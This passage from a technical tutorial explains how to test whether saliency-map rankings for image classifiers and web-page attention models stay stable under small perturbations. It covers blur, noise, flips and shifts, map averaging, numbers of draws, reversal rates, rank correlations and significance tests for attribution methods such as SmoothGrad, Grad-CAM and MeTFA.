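| 0.5 | 0.107 | 27 |
| 0.8 | 0.239 | 61 |

The last row is the default for a three-pixel kernel in PyTorch's `torchvision.transforms.functional.gaussian_blur`. This is already strong for small text, since it leaves a vertical line one pixel wide with only 52 per cent of its contrast. For screenshots, a sigma between 0.3 and 0.5 is a more cautious start. The blur is too strong if the text becomes hard to read, or if finely detailed regions score lower in every copy while plain regions don't.

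The inactive blur reduces the variety of the copies in the banner study, though the other four changes are still valid. Four yes-or-no choices allow 16 combinations instead of the 32 that five would allow. Each copy has a one-in-16 chance of receiving none of the four changes, so on average two of the 32 copies are exact duplicates of the original screenshot. These duplicates add nothing to the test and move the average slightly toward the unperturbed scores.

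### Gaussian noise

Gaussian noise adds a separate random number to every pixel. It is most useful for gradient-based attribution methods such as SmoothGrad, where it moves the image between facets of the score surface. It is less useful for an attention model on web pages, because real screenshots rarely contain grain and viewers may notice it.

A standard deviation of 1 per cent of the pixel range, or about 2.5 steps out of 255, is a cautious start. The user can double it until the class score begins to fall and then go back one level. Many classifiers first divide pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1, by roughly 0.22, so the same setting adds less noise after this step than before it. Noise of 0.1 added after the division is only about 0.022 on the original scale.

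In white areas, clipping removes the upward half of the noise and keeps the downward half, so noise with a standard deviation of 5 steps darkens a white page by about 2 steps on average and gives it a faint texture. An early network layer that responds to edges may react to this texture. If blank areas gain points in every noisy copy, the noise has added content to the page. Leaving the values unclipped avoids the darkening if the model accepts numbers outside the usual range, but the texture remains.

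### Testing each change alone

If a copy combines a shift, a flip and a colour change and the ranking reverses, there is no way to tell which change caused it. It is better to start by testing each perturbation alone on a few copies and recording how far the image, the model's output and the aligned map differ from the original. For a classifier, the output is the score of the class under study. An attention model's output is the map itself, so there are only two measurements to record.

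For colour, blur and noise, the user can measure the change in the image by the share of pixels with a new value and the average size of the difference. Shifts and flips need two comparisons. The altered copy should differ from the original, and after the user undoes the shift or flip, all pixels away from the edges should match the original exactly. If those pixels don't match, the software has probably resampled the image or moved it by the wrong amount.

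| Image | Class score | Aligned map | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Same | The perturbation did nothing |
| Same | Same | Different | The attribution method is itself random, or the alignment is wrong |
| Different | Nearly the same | Nearly the same | The map is steady under this change, or the change misses what the model is sensitive to |
| Different | Nearly the same | Different | The map is unstable, or the network is using different pixels |
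| Different | Much lower | Different | The perturbation is probably too strong |

Repeating the measurements at half and double the chosen size helps with the less certain cases. If the map hardly changes at a shift of 16 pixels but changes a lot at 8, the larger shift has realigned the image with the grid. If the map changes abruptly between two nearby strengths of brightness or blur, the cause may be a clipped value or a hard bin edge. Comparing the region scores on either side of the jump will show which button it affects.

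## Aligning the maps, averaging them and choosing the number of draws

Once each perturbation has passed these checks, the user can combine them into draws, align the maps and average them. Write x for the original image, M(x) for its saliency map and g for a perturbation. The averaged map from n draws is

A(x) = (1/n) × [g₁⁻¹M(g₁x) + g₂⁻¹M(g₂x) + … + gₙ⁻¹M(gₙx)].

Each term is evaluated from the inside out. For g₁, the perturbed copy is g₁x, its saliency map is M(g₁x), and the inverse transformation g₁⁻¹ moves the scores back to where their content sits in the original image. Zhou, Foit and colleagues (2026) use the same formula in *Enforcing Symmetries on Pre-trained ML Models for Physics* to improve networks that simulate fluids and chemical reactions. *Efficient Model-Agnostic Multi-Group Equivariant Networks* (2023) reports that applying the formula to any pretrained network takes one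 run per transformation.

### Putting the scores back in place

If a copy combines a shift and a flip, the user has to undo them in reverse order. For example, on a page 1,366 pixels wide, with columns numbered from 0 to 1,365, a shift of 10 pixels to the right moves a pixel from column 200 to column 210, and a mirror flip then moves it to column 1,155. Undoing the flip and then the shift returns its score to column 200. Undoing the shift first puts the score in column 220, which may be outside the button it belongs to.

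A shift also pushes some pixels out of the frame, so the resulting draw has no scores for them. If shifts range evenly from 15 pixels left to 15 pixels right, the leftmost column stays in view in only 16 of the 31 positions. Each pixel's average should use only the draws that contain it. Dividing by the full number of draws would count every missing score as zero and roughly halve the scores at the very edge of the page.

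Coarse maps need to be enlarged before they are aligned. Each cell in a 7-by-7 Grad-CAM map is 32 pixels wide, so a five-pixel shift is less than a sixth of a cell and can't be undone on that grid. Because the cells cover slightly different content in each shifted copy, the maps together hold finer detail than any one of them. *Augmented Grad-CAM* (2020) uses this to build a higher-resolution map from many coarse ones. In its example with VGG16, the combined map picks out a dog's legs and ears, while the ordinary map also highlights areas outside the dog.

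### SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad is the simplest use of the formula. Every perturbation adds fresh Gaussian noise, the map is the gradient, and the maps need no alignment. Smilkov and colleagues found that noise with a standard deviation of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range removed most of the speckle while keeping the structure of the image. They saw little change beyond 50 draws. They judged both settings by eye on one photo classifier and noted that the best noise level varied from image to image.

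These settings are much too strong for testing near-identical images. Noise of 10 to 20 per cent is 25 to 51 steps out of 255, which a viewer sees as heavy grain. A cautious stability test starts at about 2.5 steps. Smilkov and colleagues wanted clearer pictures of what a classifier uses and had no reason to keep the noise invisible.

The noise level also determines what the average measures. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the average of signed gradients estimates the exact gradient of a smoothed model. The smoothed model's class score for an image is the original model's average score over noisy copies of that image. More draws bring the estimate closer to the smoothed model's gradient, which can differ from the original model's gradient at the same image.

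A toy classifier with one pixel illustrates the difference. Its score is zero while the pixel's value is below 0.5 and rises with a slope of 1 above that. At a value of 0.4, the gradient is zero. With 10 per cent noise, about 16 per cent of the copies land above 0.5, so the averaged gradient settles at 0.16. With 20 per cent noise, it settles at 0.31, nearly twice as high, although both noise levels are within the recommended range.

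Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, reach a seemingly opposite conclusion, that SmoothGrad does not smooth the gradient. They show that with many draws the result is roughly the original gradient plus a series of terms that depend on the noise level and on higher derivatives (how the slope changes, how that change changes, and so on). But this series is another way of writing a local average, so it doesn't rule out smoothing. The series also requires a score without sharp corners. In the toy classifier, every higher derivative at 0.4 is zero, so the series without its error term gives a gradient of zero instead of 0.16.

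*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) measures how erratically the scores vary across a map. On this measure, SmoothGrad did better than plain integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one, but worse than two newer methods, including the paper's own. The measure is computed on one map at a time, so a map can be smooth and still rank two regions differently from the next copy's map.

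### Flips and brightness changes in pytorch-grad-cam

The software package pytorch-grad-cam has a built-in option, `aug_smooth`, that averages maps over altered copies of an image. According to pytorch-grad-cam's *Advanced Explainable AI for computer vision*, the option combines horizontal flips with multiplying the image by 1.0, 1.1 or 0.9, takes six times as long as a single map, and centres the map better on the object. The code in aitlas, a toolbox that bases its Grad-CAM functions on the package, makes all six combinations, computes a map for each, flips the mirrored maps back and takes the mean. A lightly edited copy of the package's own file on Hugging Face contains the same loop.

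The six copies are the same every time, so running the option again gives no new information about stability. The multiplication may also change contrast rather than do what its description suggests. Classifiers usually receive images with an average colour already subtracted, and the code multiplies whatever it receives. If the average is 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1, a factor of 1.1 moves white from 1 to 1.055 and black from 0 to −0.045, making light areas lighter and dark areas darker.

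A more serious problem is that if the user doesn't specify a class, the code picks the highest-scoring class separately for each of the six copies, so the average can mix classes without warning.

### Why a complete set of flips gives exact equivariance

Averaging an image's saliency map with the flipped-back map of its mirror image makes the result exactly equivariant under that flip, even if the model is not. For example, if the left and right buttons score 161 and 160 in the original page's map, and 155 and 163 in the mirrored page's map once it is flipped back, their averages are 158 and 161.5. Starting from the mirrored page averages the same two maps, both mirrored, so the buttons get the same scores at mirrored positions.

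The general proof works the same way. The transformations must form a group, meaning that combining any two of them, or undoing one, gives another transformation in the set. Transforming the image in advance then only changes the order in which the maps enter the average. Crabbé and van der Schaar prove this for explanations that should stay the same when the image moves, such as a list of the concepts a network has detected. Their formula has no inverse step because such a list has no positions to restore. A saliency map needs the inverse step, because without it the formula would average the left button's score with the right button's. Zhou and colleagues prove the version with the inverse.

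The exact result requires averaging over the whole group. When Crabbé and van der Schaar averaged over a growing sample of shifts, on heartbeat recordings and small pictures of clothing, the explanations became steadily more invariant but reached a perfect score only with the complete set. Horizontal and vertical flips form a group of four (neither, one, the other or both), so covering it takes only four maps. Shifts of up to 15 pixels don't form a group, because two shifts of 10 pixels make one of 20. Blur and noise don't either, because nothing in the set reverses them. With any of these three perturbations, the averaged map is at best approximately equivariant.

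Equivariance obtained this way does not indicate whether the model is reliable. The averaged map would pass a flip test even if the model's separate maps disagreed completely, so the user has to measure the disagreement before averaging. Crabbé and van der Schaar add that enforcing invariance makes sense only if the model being explained is invariant, and they prefer explanation methods that are invariant without averaging.

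Zhou and colleagues restate a result that averaging over a group of transformations can't increase a model's expected squared error if the correct output transforms along with the input and transformed inputs are as common as the originals. In their experiments, averaging brought no improvement on a dataset of shearing fluids, where the physical laws were symmetric but the starting conditions were not. Web pages also fail the second condition, since mirrored ones hardly ever occur.

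### What averaging removes and what it leaves

Each draw's score is the sum of the correct score, an error shared by every draw, and a random error that differs from draw to draw. Averaging reduces only the random error. If single draws have a standard deviation of s, the average of n independent draws has a standard error of s/√n, so halving the standard error takes four times as many draws.

In the five invented draws for the toy image, the left region's lead was 4, −3, 2, −2 and 6 points. The mean lead is 1.4 points and the standard deviation is 3.8. The standard error is 1.7 points with five draws and, if the spread stays the same, would be 0.7 with 32 and 0.3 with 128. The calculation should use the lead in each draw, because the two regions' scores moved in opposite directions here and treating them as independent would give a standard deviation of 2.9, which is too low.

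Averaging doesn't reduce an error that every draw shares. If an attention model overrates everything near the middle of the page by 10 points, the average of a thousand slightly shifted copies will too. The standard error will still be tiny, because it measures only how much the draws differ from one another.

The average describes a neighbourhood of images, so the value it converges to depends on the perturbation settings. Doubling the size of the perturbations changes that value, as does raising the share of flipped copies from a quarter to a half. Two users who average thousands of draws with different settings can therefore both get precise results that disagree.

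### Averaging the maps or the region scores

To get one score per region, a user can average the maps and then score the region, or score the region in each draw and then average the scores. The order makes no difference if the score is the region's mean and all its pixels stay in view, but it does if the score is the region's maximum.

Averaging the maps and then taking each region's maximum can rank regions differently from taking the maximum in each draw and then averaging. For example, a button might have two bright pixels that score 250 and 150 in one draw and 150 and 250 in the next. Averaging the maps gives both pixels 200, so the button's maximum is 200. Taking the maximum in each draw gives 250 both times, so the average maximum is 250. Another button whose brightest pixel scores 220 in both draws would rank first by the averaged map and second by the average maximum. The maximum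 of the averaged map can never exceed the average of the maxima, but the gap can differ between regions.

The average of the maxima also favours large regions. Suppose one button covers 100 pixels and another 2,500, every pixel has a true score of 100, and each map adds independent noise to each pixel with a standard deviation of 10. The highest pixel then averages about 125 in the smaller button and 135 in the larger, and more draws won't close this gap. Averaging 32 maps before taking the maxima reduces the standard deviation to about 1.8 and the maxima to about 104 and 106. The effect is smaller in real maps because neighbouring pixels share much of their noise.

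A real peak may move by a few pixels from copy to copy as the network's grid falls differently on the content. Averaging the maps flattens such a peak even if it is strong in every copy. Averaging the maps before scoring therefore suits a user who wants the score of a fixed spot, while scoring each map first suits one who wants the height of a typical peak. Either is defensible if the report states it. Counting reversals requires a score from each draw in both cases. It is often easier to get these scores by applying the shift or flip to the box's coordinates and scoring that region in the altered copy than by realigning the maps.

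### Scales, signs and outlying draws

Many programs rescale each map from 0 to 255 or from 0 to 1, so the same value can represent different raw scores in two draws. Here are two draws before and after rescaling, assuming the lowest raw score on each page is zero.

| | Button A | Button B | Page maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw 1, raw | 8 | 6 | 10 |
| Draw 2, raw | 12 | 15 | 30 |
| Raw average | 10 | 10.5 | |
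| Draw 1, rescaled to 255 | 204 | 153 | 255 |
| Draw 2, rescaled to 255 | 102 | 127.5 | 255 |
| Rescaled average | 153 | 140 | |

Button B leads in the raw average and button A leads in the rescaled average. Rescaling gave a raw point in draw 1 three times the weight of a raw point in draw 2, because something elsewhere on the page had a high score in draw 2. DeepRare rescales every map this way. The `aug_smooth` code does too, so a copy in which the class barely registers counts as much as one in which it scores highly.

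If the raw scores share a meaningful unit, it is better to average them and rescale once at the end. If their overall size varies for no good reason, they need rescaling before they are averaged, but the maximum is a poor basis for this because a single outlying pixel can determine it. For that reason, Binder and colleagues divide each averaged map by the square root of the sum of its squared scores, which depends on all the pixels. The same calculation can put separate draws on a common scale.

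Smilkov and colleagues deal with outliers differently, by capping scores at roughly the 99th percentile so that a few extreme pixels don't leave the rest of the picture black. This helps with display, but it should come after any ranking because it gives the top 500 or so pixels in a 224 by 224 image the same score.

Gradients with opposite signs also cancel when averaged. A pixel with a gradient of +4 in half the draws and −4 in the other half averages zero, although changing it would affect the class score in every copy. Taking absolute values first gives it 4, but it also stops noise from cancelling. If a pixel's true gradient is zero and the noise has a standard deviation of 10, its absolute values average about 8 with any number of draws, so it would outrank a pixel with a steady gradient of 5.

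Whether to keep the sign or take absolute values before averaging depends on what the sign means. Smilkov and colleagues kept it for handwritten digits, which are always white, so a positive gradient is evidence for the digit. For ordinary photographs they found absolute values clearer, since a ball can be darker or lighter than its background. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that an average of absolute values is no longer the gradient of any smoothed model. Grad-CAM has a milder form of this problem because it discards negative values in each map. Scores of +3 and −3 become 3 and 0, which average 1.5 instead of 0.

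A single bad draw can distort a mean. If a button scores 160, 161, 162, 161 and 40, the mean is 137 and the median is 161. But the median is less precise when errors are bell-shaped, needing about 57 per cent more draws to match the mean. It can also hide a real split. If a button scores 200 in 17 draws and 100 in 15, the median is 200, even though almost half the draws scored far lower. The mean is the better default, with the median as a check. When the two differ widely, the user should look at the separate maps, because the cause may be a misaligned copy or a bright strip along the edge.

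GitHub's *Image Test Time Augmentation with PyTorch!* describes ttach, the library that `aug_smooth` uses. ttach can also merge results by their maximum or geometric mean, but neither suits most saliency maps. The maximum keeps the most extreme draw, and the geometric mean gives a pixel zero if it scores zero in any draw. Zero scores are common with Grad-CAM.

### How many draws are enough

The number of draws varies widely between papers. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) follows the original advice, with about 50 draws and noise of 5 to 20 per cent. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses 20 draws. *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution* (2025), which applies SmoothGrad to text, uses five to save computing time.

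A map's pixel scores can keep changing as draws are added, even when the map looks much the same. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen found this in *SAM* (2020) when they raised the number of SmoothGrad draws from 50 to as many as 800. The number of draws needed also depends on the network. In one example, the total change between 50 and 800 draws was over five times as large for an ordinary ResNet-50 as for a version trained to resist small pixel changes.

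Binder and colleagues measured convergence. For each of the first 1,000 images in the ImageNet validation set, they made two separate groups of m altered copies, averaged the maps in each group and calculated the distance between the two averages. They used m values of 25, 50 and 100 on three networks, and tested Gaussian noise and random colour changes separately. The colour changes varied brightness between 0.875 and 1.125 times the original, contrast between 0.5 and 1.5, saturation between 0.8 and 1.2, and hue by up to 0.1. These colour changes are far larger than the 2 per cent changes in the cookie-banner study, so the resulting distances can't be used to predict those in a test with barely visible changes.

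The study compared gradients with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an attribution method that passes the class score back through the network and divides it among the inputs. Without normalisation, the distances for squared gradients on ResNet-50 with colour changes were more than 1,000 times those for one version of LRP, mostly because the units differ. After normalisation, the ratio was 2.1 with 25 copies and 3.0 with 100. For a second version of LRP, the ratios were 0.9 and 1.3, so the gradients were slightly more consistent than this version with 25 copies.

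In theory, both methods' errors fall as one over the square root of m, which would keep each ratio constant. The rising ratios suggest that the squared gradients converged more slowly. Without normalisation, the ratio rose by 44 per cent between 25 and 100 copies. If the LRP distance halved, as the theory predicts, the gradient distance fell by only 28 per cent. Squaring probably slows convergence by letting a few copies with very large gradients dominate the average. With the gradient multiplied by the pixel value instead of squared, the ratio stayed almost constant.

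The same comparison works on a single image. A user with 32 independent draws can split them into two groups of 16 and average each group. Half the typical difference between the two averages estimates the random error in the full average.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a guarantee without any assumption about how the scores vary. It requires only independent draws and scores within a known range. For scores between 0 and 1, the chance that an average of n draws misses its long-run value by t or more is at most

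2 × exp(−2nt²).

Setting this to 5 per cent with n = 32 gives t = √(ln 40 / 64), or 0.24. So 32 draws guarantee a button's average score only to within 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 61 points out of 255. Guaranteeing it to within 0.05 takes 738 draws.

The usual standard error is far more optimistic. The left region's scores in the five toy draws had a standard deviation of 2.4 points. If that spread is typical, the 95 per cent margins compare as follows:

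| Draws | Margin from the standard error | Margin guaranteed by Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | ±1.7 points | ±122 points |
| 32 | ±0.8 | ±61 |
| 128 | ±0.4 | ±31 |
| 512 | ±0.2 | ±15 |

Hoeffding's margin is wide because it allows for the worst case, in which a button scores 0 in half the copies and 255 in the rest. The standard error uses the spread the user observed, which is reasonable unless the sample misses something rare. If one copy in 50 triggers a failure that lowers a button's score by 100 points, there is a 52 per cent chance that 32 draws will include no such copy. In that case, the scores would look tightly grouped, but their average would be 2 points too high.

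The guarantee is often useless in practice for attribution maps. In one version of LRP, the scores of all the inputs add up to no more than 1. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, so the average score is below 0.000007, and a margin of 0.24 is too wide to be useful for any single score. Binder and colleagues' bound for the other version grows with depth, and for a network of ten layers it allows a range of 786,432. Users can take from the theory how quickly the error falls with more draws, but they have to measure its size themselves.

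With the same number of samples per image, the error bound is also much tighter for a benchmark average than for a single image. Crabbé and van der Schaar calculate that with 50 samples for each of 1,000 test examples, the chance of an error above 0.02 in their average score is less than one in 10,000. For one example with 50 samples, the inequality they use gives a 95 per cent margin of 0.38, on a scale from −1 to 1.

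A practical way to choose the number of draws is to run about 30, calculate the standard deviation s of the lead, and decide on an acceptable margin h. The number needed is then about (1.96 × s/h)². With the toy image's standard deviation of 3.8 points, a margin of half a point takes about 230 draws, and a margin of 1.4 points, as wide as the lead, takes 29.

### Listing every combination instead of drawing at random

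When the perturbations are yes-or-no choices, random draws repeat some combinations and miss others. The 32 copies in the cookie-banner study cover only about 20 of the 32 combinations, because each combination has a 36 per cent chance, (31/32)³², of never coming up. Drawing at random until every combination has appeared takes 130 draws on average, whereas making each combination once takes 32.

A complete list is also balanced because each change appears in exactly 16 of the 32 copies. Comparing those 16 with the other 16 gives the change's average effect. With random draws, a horizontal flip could appear in 22 copies. If flipping lowered the left region's lead by 10 points, the six extra flips would lower the average lead by 1.9 points, enough to reverse a ranking based on a lead of 1.4 points.

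The list fixes which changes each copy receives but not their size. A shift can still be 3 pixels or 14, and one pass uses only one random size for each change in each combination. The user can repeat the list with new sizes and compare the averages of the passes. The formula s/√n would usually overstate the error in these averages, because part of the spread between copies comes from the combinations, which are the same in every pass. Without its ineffective blur, the cookie-banner study could have covered every combination twice in 32 runs.

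## Measuring whether the ranking is stable

An average alone can't show whether the ranking is stable, because it shows which region scores higher overall but not how often the other region scored higher. To find that out, the user has to keep each region's score from every draw and compare the draws.

The comparison can show whether the averaged order is settled, meaning that more draws with the same settings are unlikely to reverse it, and, separately, whether a single run would have given that order. A lead can be settled in the average even if a single run reproduces it only slightly more than half the time. Neither result shows whether the lead is large enough to matter, which is what the 7 per cent threshold in the cookie-banner study was for.

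### The averaged order and the single run

Suppose the left region leads the right by 3 points on average, and the lead has a standard deviation of 10 points from draw to draw.

| Draws | Standard error | 95% range for the average lead | Expected reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1.8 | −0.5 to 6.5 | 38% |
| 128 | 0.9 | 1.3 to 4.7 | 38% |
| 512 | 0.44 | 2.1 to 3.9 | 38% |

With 32 draws the range includes zero, so the averaged order isn't settled, but with 512 draws it clearly is. The reversal rate stays the same because more draws don't reduce the spread of the single draws. Zero is 0.3 standard deviations below the mean lead, so if the leads follow a normal distribution, 38 per cent of the draws fall below zero. Two people who each computed one map from a different random copy would then report opposite orders 47 per cent of the time.

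Counting the reversals is safer than calculating them from the mean and standard deviation. If the left region leads by 5.3 points in 95 per cent of draws and trails by 40.6 in the rest, the mean is 3, the standard deviation is 10 and the reversal rate is 5 per cent. If it trails by 1.2 points in 85 per cent of draws and leads by 26.8 in the rest, the mean and standard deviation are the same, but the reversal rate is 85 per cent. The averaged map would then rank the left region first even though it trails in most draws.

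A reversal rate based on few draws is imprecise. Twelve reversals in 32 draws is a rate of 37.5 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from about 23 to 55 per cent. The true rate may be above zero even when no reversals are observed. *Quantifying Ranking Instability Across Evaluation Protocol Axes in Gene Regulatory Network Benchmarking* (2026) found no reversals among 165 pairs after a change in how gene names were matched, and reported an upper bound of 2.28 per cent. This agrees with Wilson's formula, which gives an upper bound of 3.84/(n + 3.84) for zero reversals in n draws, or 10.7 per cent for 32 draws.

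The reversal count is also slightly too low when the same draws are used to set the averaged order. Two regions with no real difference should reverse in 50 per cent of draws, but with 32 draws the measured rate averages about 44 per cent. A user can avoid this by setting the order with half the draws and counting reversals in the other half.

### Comparing two regions within each draw

These calculations use each draw's lead because both scores come from the same altered copy. Suppose each region's score has a standard deviation of 20 points, but the two scores tend to rise and fall together, so the lead has a standard deviation of only 10. Treating the scores as independent would give a standard deviation of 28 for the lead and an expected reversal rate of 46 per cent of draws instead of 38.

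*Do Image-Text Metrics Respect Semantic Invariances?* (2026) assumes independence when it estimates the "risk of ranking-flip" for systems with nearly tied scores. It considers a gap of a given size, such as 0.7 per cent, without choosing a particular pair of systems, so it has no paired scores to compare, whereas someone testing two buttons on one screenshot does.

The sign test uses only the direction of each difference. If neither region had an advantage, each draw would be like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 24 to 8 in 32 tosses, in either direction, is 0.007. So if 24 of 32 draws favour the same region, there is good evidence that it usually scores higher, even though the reversal rate is 25 per cent.

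In the example with an average lead of 3 points, about 20 of 32 draws would agree, for a p-value of 0.22. With 512 draws, about 316 would agree and the p-value would be below one in a million, but single runs would be no more reliable. A small p-value is evidence that the reversal rate is below 50 per cent, but with enough draws, a rate of 38 per cent can produce one as easily as a rate of 5 per cent.

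At the usual 5 per cent level, the sign test requires at least 23 of 32 draws to agree. Five draws are too few, since even five out of five gives a p-value of 0.06. The test also requires independent draws, and it ignores how large each lead is, so it can favour the region with the lower average, as it would in the example with an 85 per cent reversal rate.

### Rankings of many regions or pixels

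Two common measures compare whole rankings. Kendall's correlation looks at every pair of items and counts C pairs in the same order and D pairs in the opposite order:

τ = (C − D) / (C + D), if there are no ties.

Spearman's correlation uses the distance d that each of n items moves in the ranking:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1)).

Both give 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026), in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, use Kendall's for individual explanations because it responds more to local swaps, and Spearman's for broad trends. Here is how each responds to changes in a ranking of five regions:

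| Change | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|
| The top two swap places | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| The bottom two swap places | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| The top region drops to last | 0 | 0.2 |

Neither measure gives extra weight to the top of the ranking, so a user who cares only about first place should check it separately. Kendall's τ is easier to relate to the reversal rate, because the share of pairs in the opposite order is (1 − τ)/2. A τ of 0.8 means that 10 per cent of pairs have reversed.

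Published definitions of Kendall's correlation vary. *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) describes it as the share of feature pairs that two maps rank in the same order, which runs from 0 to 1. But its printed formula counts only the pairs in which the earlier-numbered feature scores higher in both maps, so two identical maps would typically get about 0.5.

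Kendall's W measures agreement among several rankings, from 0 for none to 1 for complete agreement. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) uses it to test LIME, an attribution method that hides random groups of image segments and fits a simple model to the resulting class scores. Over ten runs on each of 100 images, W for the ten highest-ranked segments averaged 0.889 for LIME, 0.852 for the variant LILI, and 0.723 for the variant LIME-G. These values are higher than the equivalent average Spearman correlations between pairs of runs. With ten rankings, a W of 0.723 corresponds to an average correlation of 0.69. Each image stayed the same across its ten runs, so the disagreement comes from LIME's own random choices.

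Rank correlations between single pixels' scores depend heavily on the background. An image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 1.26 billion pairs of pixels, and most of them may be pairs of unimportant pixels with similar scores. Top-k overlap avoids this by measuring the share of the k highest-scoring pixels that two maps have in common. The top 5 per cent of such an image is about 2,509 pixels, and two unrelated maps would share 5 per cent of those by chance.

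Top-k overlap ignores the order of the selected pixels but is sensitive to their position. If a highlighted strip four pixels wide moves sideways by one pixel, its overlap with the original falls to 75 per cent, so the maps have to be aligned before they are compared. High overlap across random draws is weaker evidence of stability than a certificate, which proves that a pixel stays in the top k under every change up to a stated size.

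### Similarity of whole maps

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the local brightness, contrast and pattern of two maps. Mikriukov and colleagues use it for images because rank correlations ignore where pixels are. Bansal and colleagues use it alongside Spearman's correlation and a comparison of edge directions to cover different kinds of similarity.

SSIM is a poor substitute for a ranking measure. Halving every score in a map leaves the ranking unchanged but lowers SSIM to about 0.64. Swapping the scores of two buttons that score 161 and 160 changes the ranking but hardly affects SSIM.

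In *COSE*, Daroya, Sun and Maji (2023) measured stability with SSIM. They altered images with shifts, rotations, flips, blur and colour changes, reversed any shift, rotation or flip on each altered copy's map, and compared the result with the original image's map. Their consistency score is the average SSIM over the copies whose predicted class stayed the same. When the class changes, a good map should change too, so those copies count towards a separate sensitivity score, the average of 1 − SSIM. The sensitivity score also includes comparisons between the finished network's maps and those of earlier versions, saved during training, that made different predictions.

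COSE is the harmonic mean of the two scores:

COSE = 2 × consistency × sensitivity / (consistency + sensitivity).

Edge effects aside, a method that gave every pixel the same score in every image would have perfect consistency, zero sensitivity and a COSE of zero.

Daroya and colleagues compared seven attribution methods on five datasets. Grad-CAM had the highest average consistency and the highest overall COSE, 64.7 per cent. SmoothGrad scored 57.9 per cent. They found SmoothGrad's maps unstable under input changes even though the method averages over noisy copies of the image, so stability under noise does not guarantee stability under a flip or a colour change.

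Grad-CAM is consistent partly because its maps are coarse. Large highlighted areas still overlap after a small movement, but they also hide changes in the evidence. On photographs of bird species, where small details separate the classes, Grad-CAM's COSE for one network was 44.0 per cent, compared with 60.1 per cent for integrated gradients.

Keeping only the copies with an unchanged class is a useful but loose filter. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, trained a small network and found altered inputs that kept their class even though the network's internal features had become similar to those of the other class. They therefore divide the change in the explanation by the change in the internal features or the class scores. A map that changes a lot while these hardly change is unstable, but a map that changes along with them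 may be correctly following the network. An attention model has no predicted class, so neither the filter nor the division by class scores applies to it.

### Testing each pixel against a threshold

The median test for feature attribution, MeTFA, checks whether a pixel is reliably important. In *Is your explanation stable?*, Gan, Ji and colleagues (2022) add random noise to N copies of the image and compute a saliency map from each. For each pixel, the counting variable is the number of maps in which the pixel's score reaches a threshold h.

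The method chooses a threshold h for each image by splitting the scores into a high group and a low group. If a pixel's median score is exactly h, each map has a 50 per cent chance of reaching h, and the number of maps that do follows the same binomial distribution as coin tosses. With the default of ten maps, nine scores above h give a one-sided p-value of 0.011, while eight give 0.055. At the 5 per cent level, a pixel is therefore significantly important if at least nine maps reach h, significantly unimportant if at most one does, and undecided otherwise.

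The same approach works for two regions. If the user measures one region's lead over the other in each draw and sets h to zero, the count becomes the sign test described above.

MeTFA can also produce a smoothed map. It sorts each pixel's scores, finds a confidence interval for the median, and averages the scores inside it. With ten maps, the paper's formula averages the second-lowest through eighth-lowest scores. This drops one low score and two high ones, so the result is slightly too low.

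Gan and colleagues tested uniform noise between −0.1 and 0.1, normal noise with a variance of 0.01, and random changes of up to 10 per cent in each pixel's brightness. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the normal noise has a standard deviation of 10 per cent of the range, far more than a barely visible change. They first applied MeTFA to RISE, an attribution method that hides random parts of an image and records the class score. On 100 images, smoothing with normal noise lowered the average standard deviation of a pixel's score from 0.116 to 0.050. The smoothing helped even when the test used a different type of noise.

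Most of that gain probably comes from combining several maps. When Gan and colleagues compared MeTFA with SmoothGrad's plain average on ResNet-50, using the same noisy copies, MeTFA's standard deviation was only 2 to 11 per cent lower. The smoothing also made RISE perform slightly worse, with its insertion test score minus its deletion test score falling from 0.401 to 0.374.

The significance test was more useful for finding which surroundings a network relied on when it outlined objects in street scenes. The significant area covered 2 per cent of the area of the original attribution maps for trees, 8 per cent for cars and 40 per cent for riders, and it preserved at least 99 per cent of the maps' faithfulness score. The larger area for riders makes sense, since a bicycle is good evidence that the person on it is a rider.

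MeTFA tests each pixel separately. To save computing time, Gan and colleagues did not correct for the number of tests. If every pixel in a 224 by 224 image had a median exactly at the threshold, testing with ten maps would mark about 540 of them as significantly important. MeTFA's coloured map is therefore more reliable for areas than for individual pixels. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, would require at least 20 maps, and with exactly 20, every score would have to reach the threshold.

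### Testing the top of a ranking

Testing regions against one another raises the same problem. Twenty regions form 190 pairs, and if none really differed, testing every pair at the 5 per cent level would produce nine or ten false positives on average. With a Bonferroni correction, the sign test would need 27 of 32 draws to agree instead of 23.

*Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) describes a way to reduce this loss by testing only the top of the ranking. To verify an order, they compare the highest score with all the others. If it passes every comparison, they compare the next score with everything below it, stopping at the first failure. This gives a number K, and the chance of any error in the order of the top K features is at most the chosen rate, such as 5 per cent.

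To verify a set, the user fixes K in advance and checks that each of the top K features beats every feature outside the set. The order within the set doesn't matter. A set is often easier to verify than an order, because two near-equal features at the top can swap places without leaving the set.

The tests also account for using the same data to identify the top-ranked feature and to test its rank. The highest score is often highest partly by luck, so an ordinary one-sided test exaggerates the evidence for it. Goldwasser and Hooker therefore calculate each p-value conditional on that feature having ranked first. When the runner-up is the hardest feature to rule out, the top feature must lead it by 1.96 standard errors for a 5 per cent error rate, instead of the ordinary 1.64.

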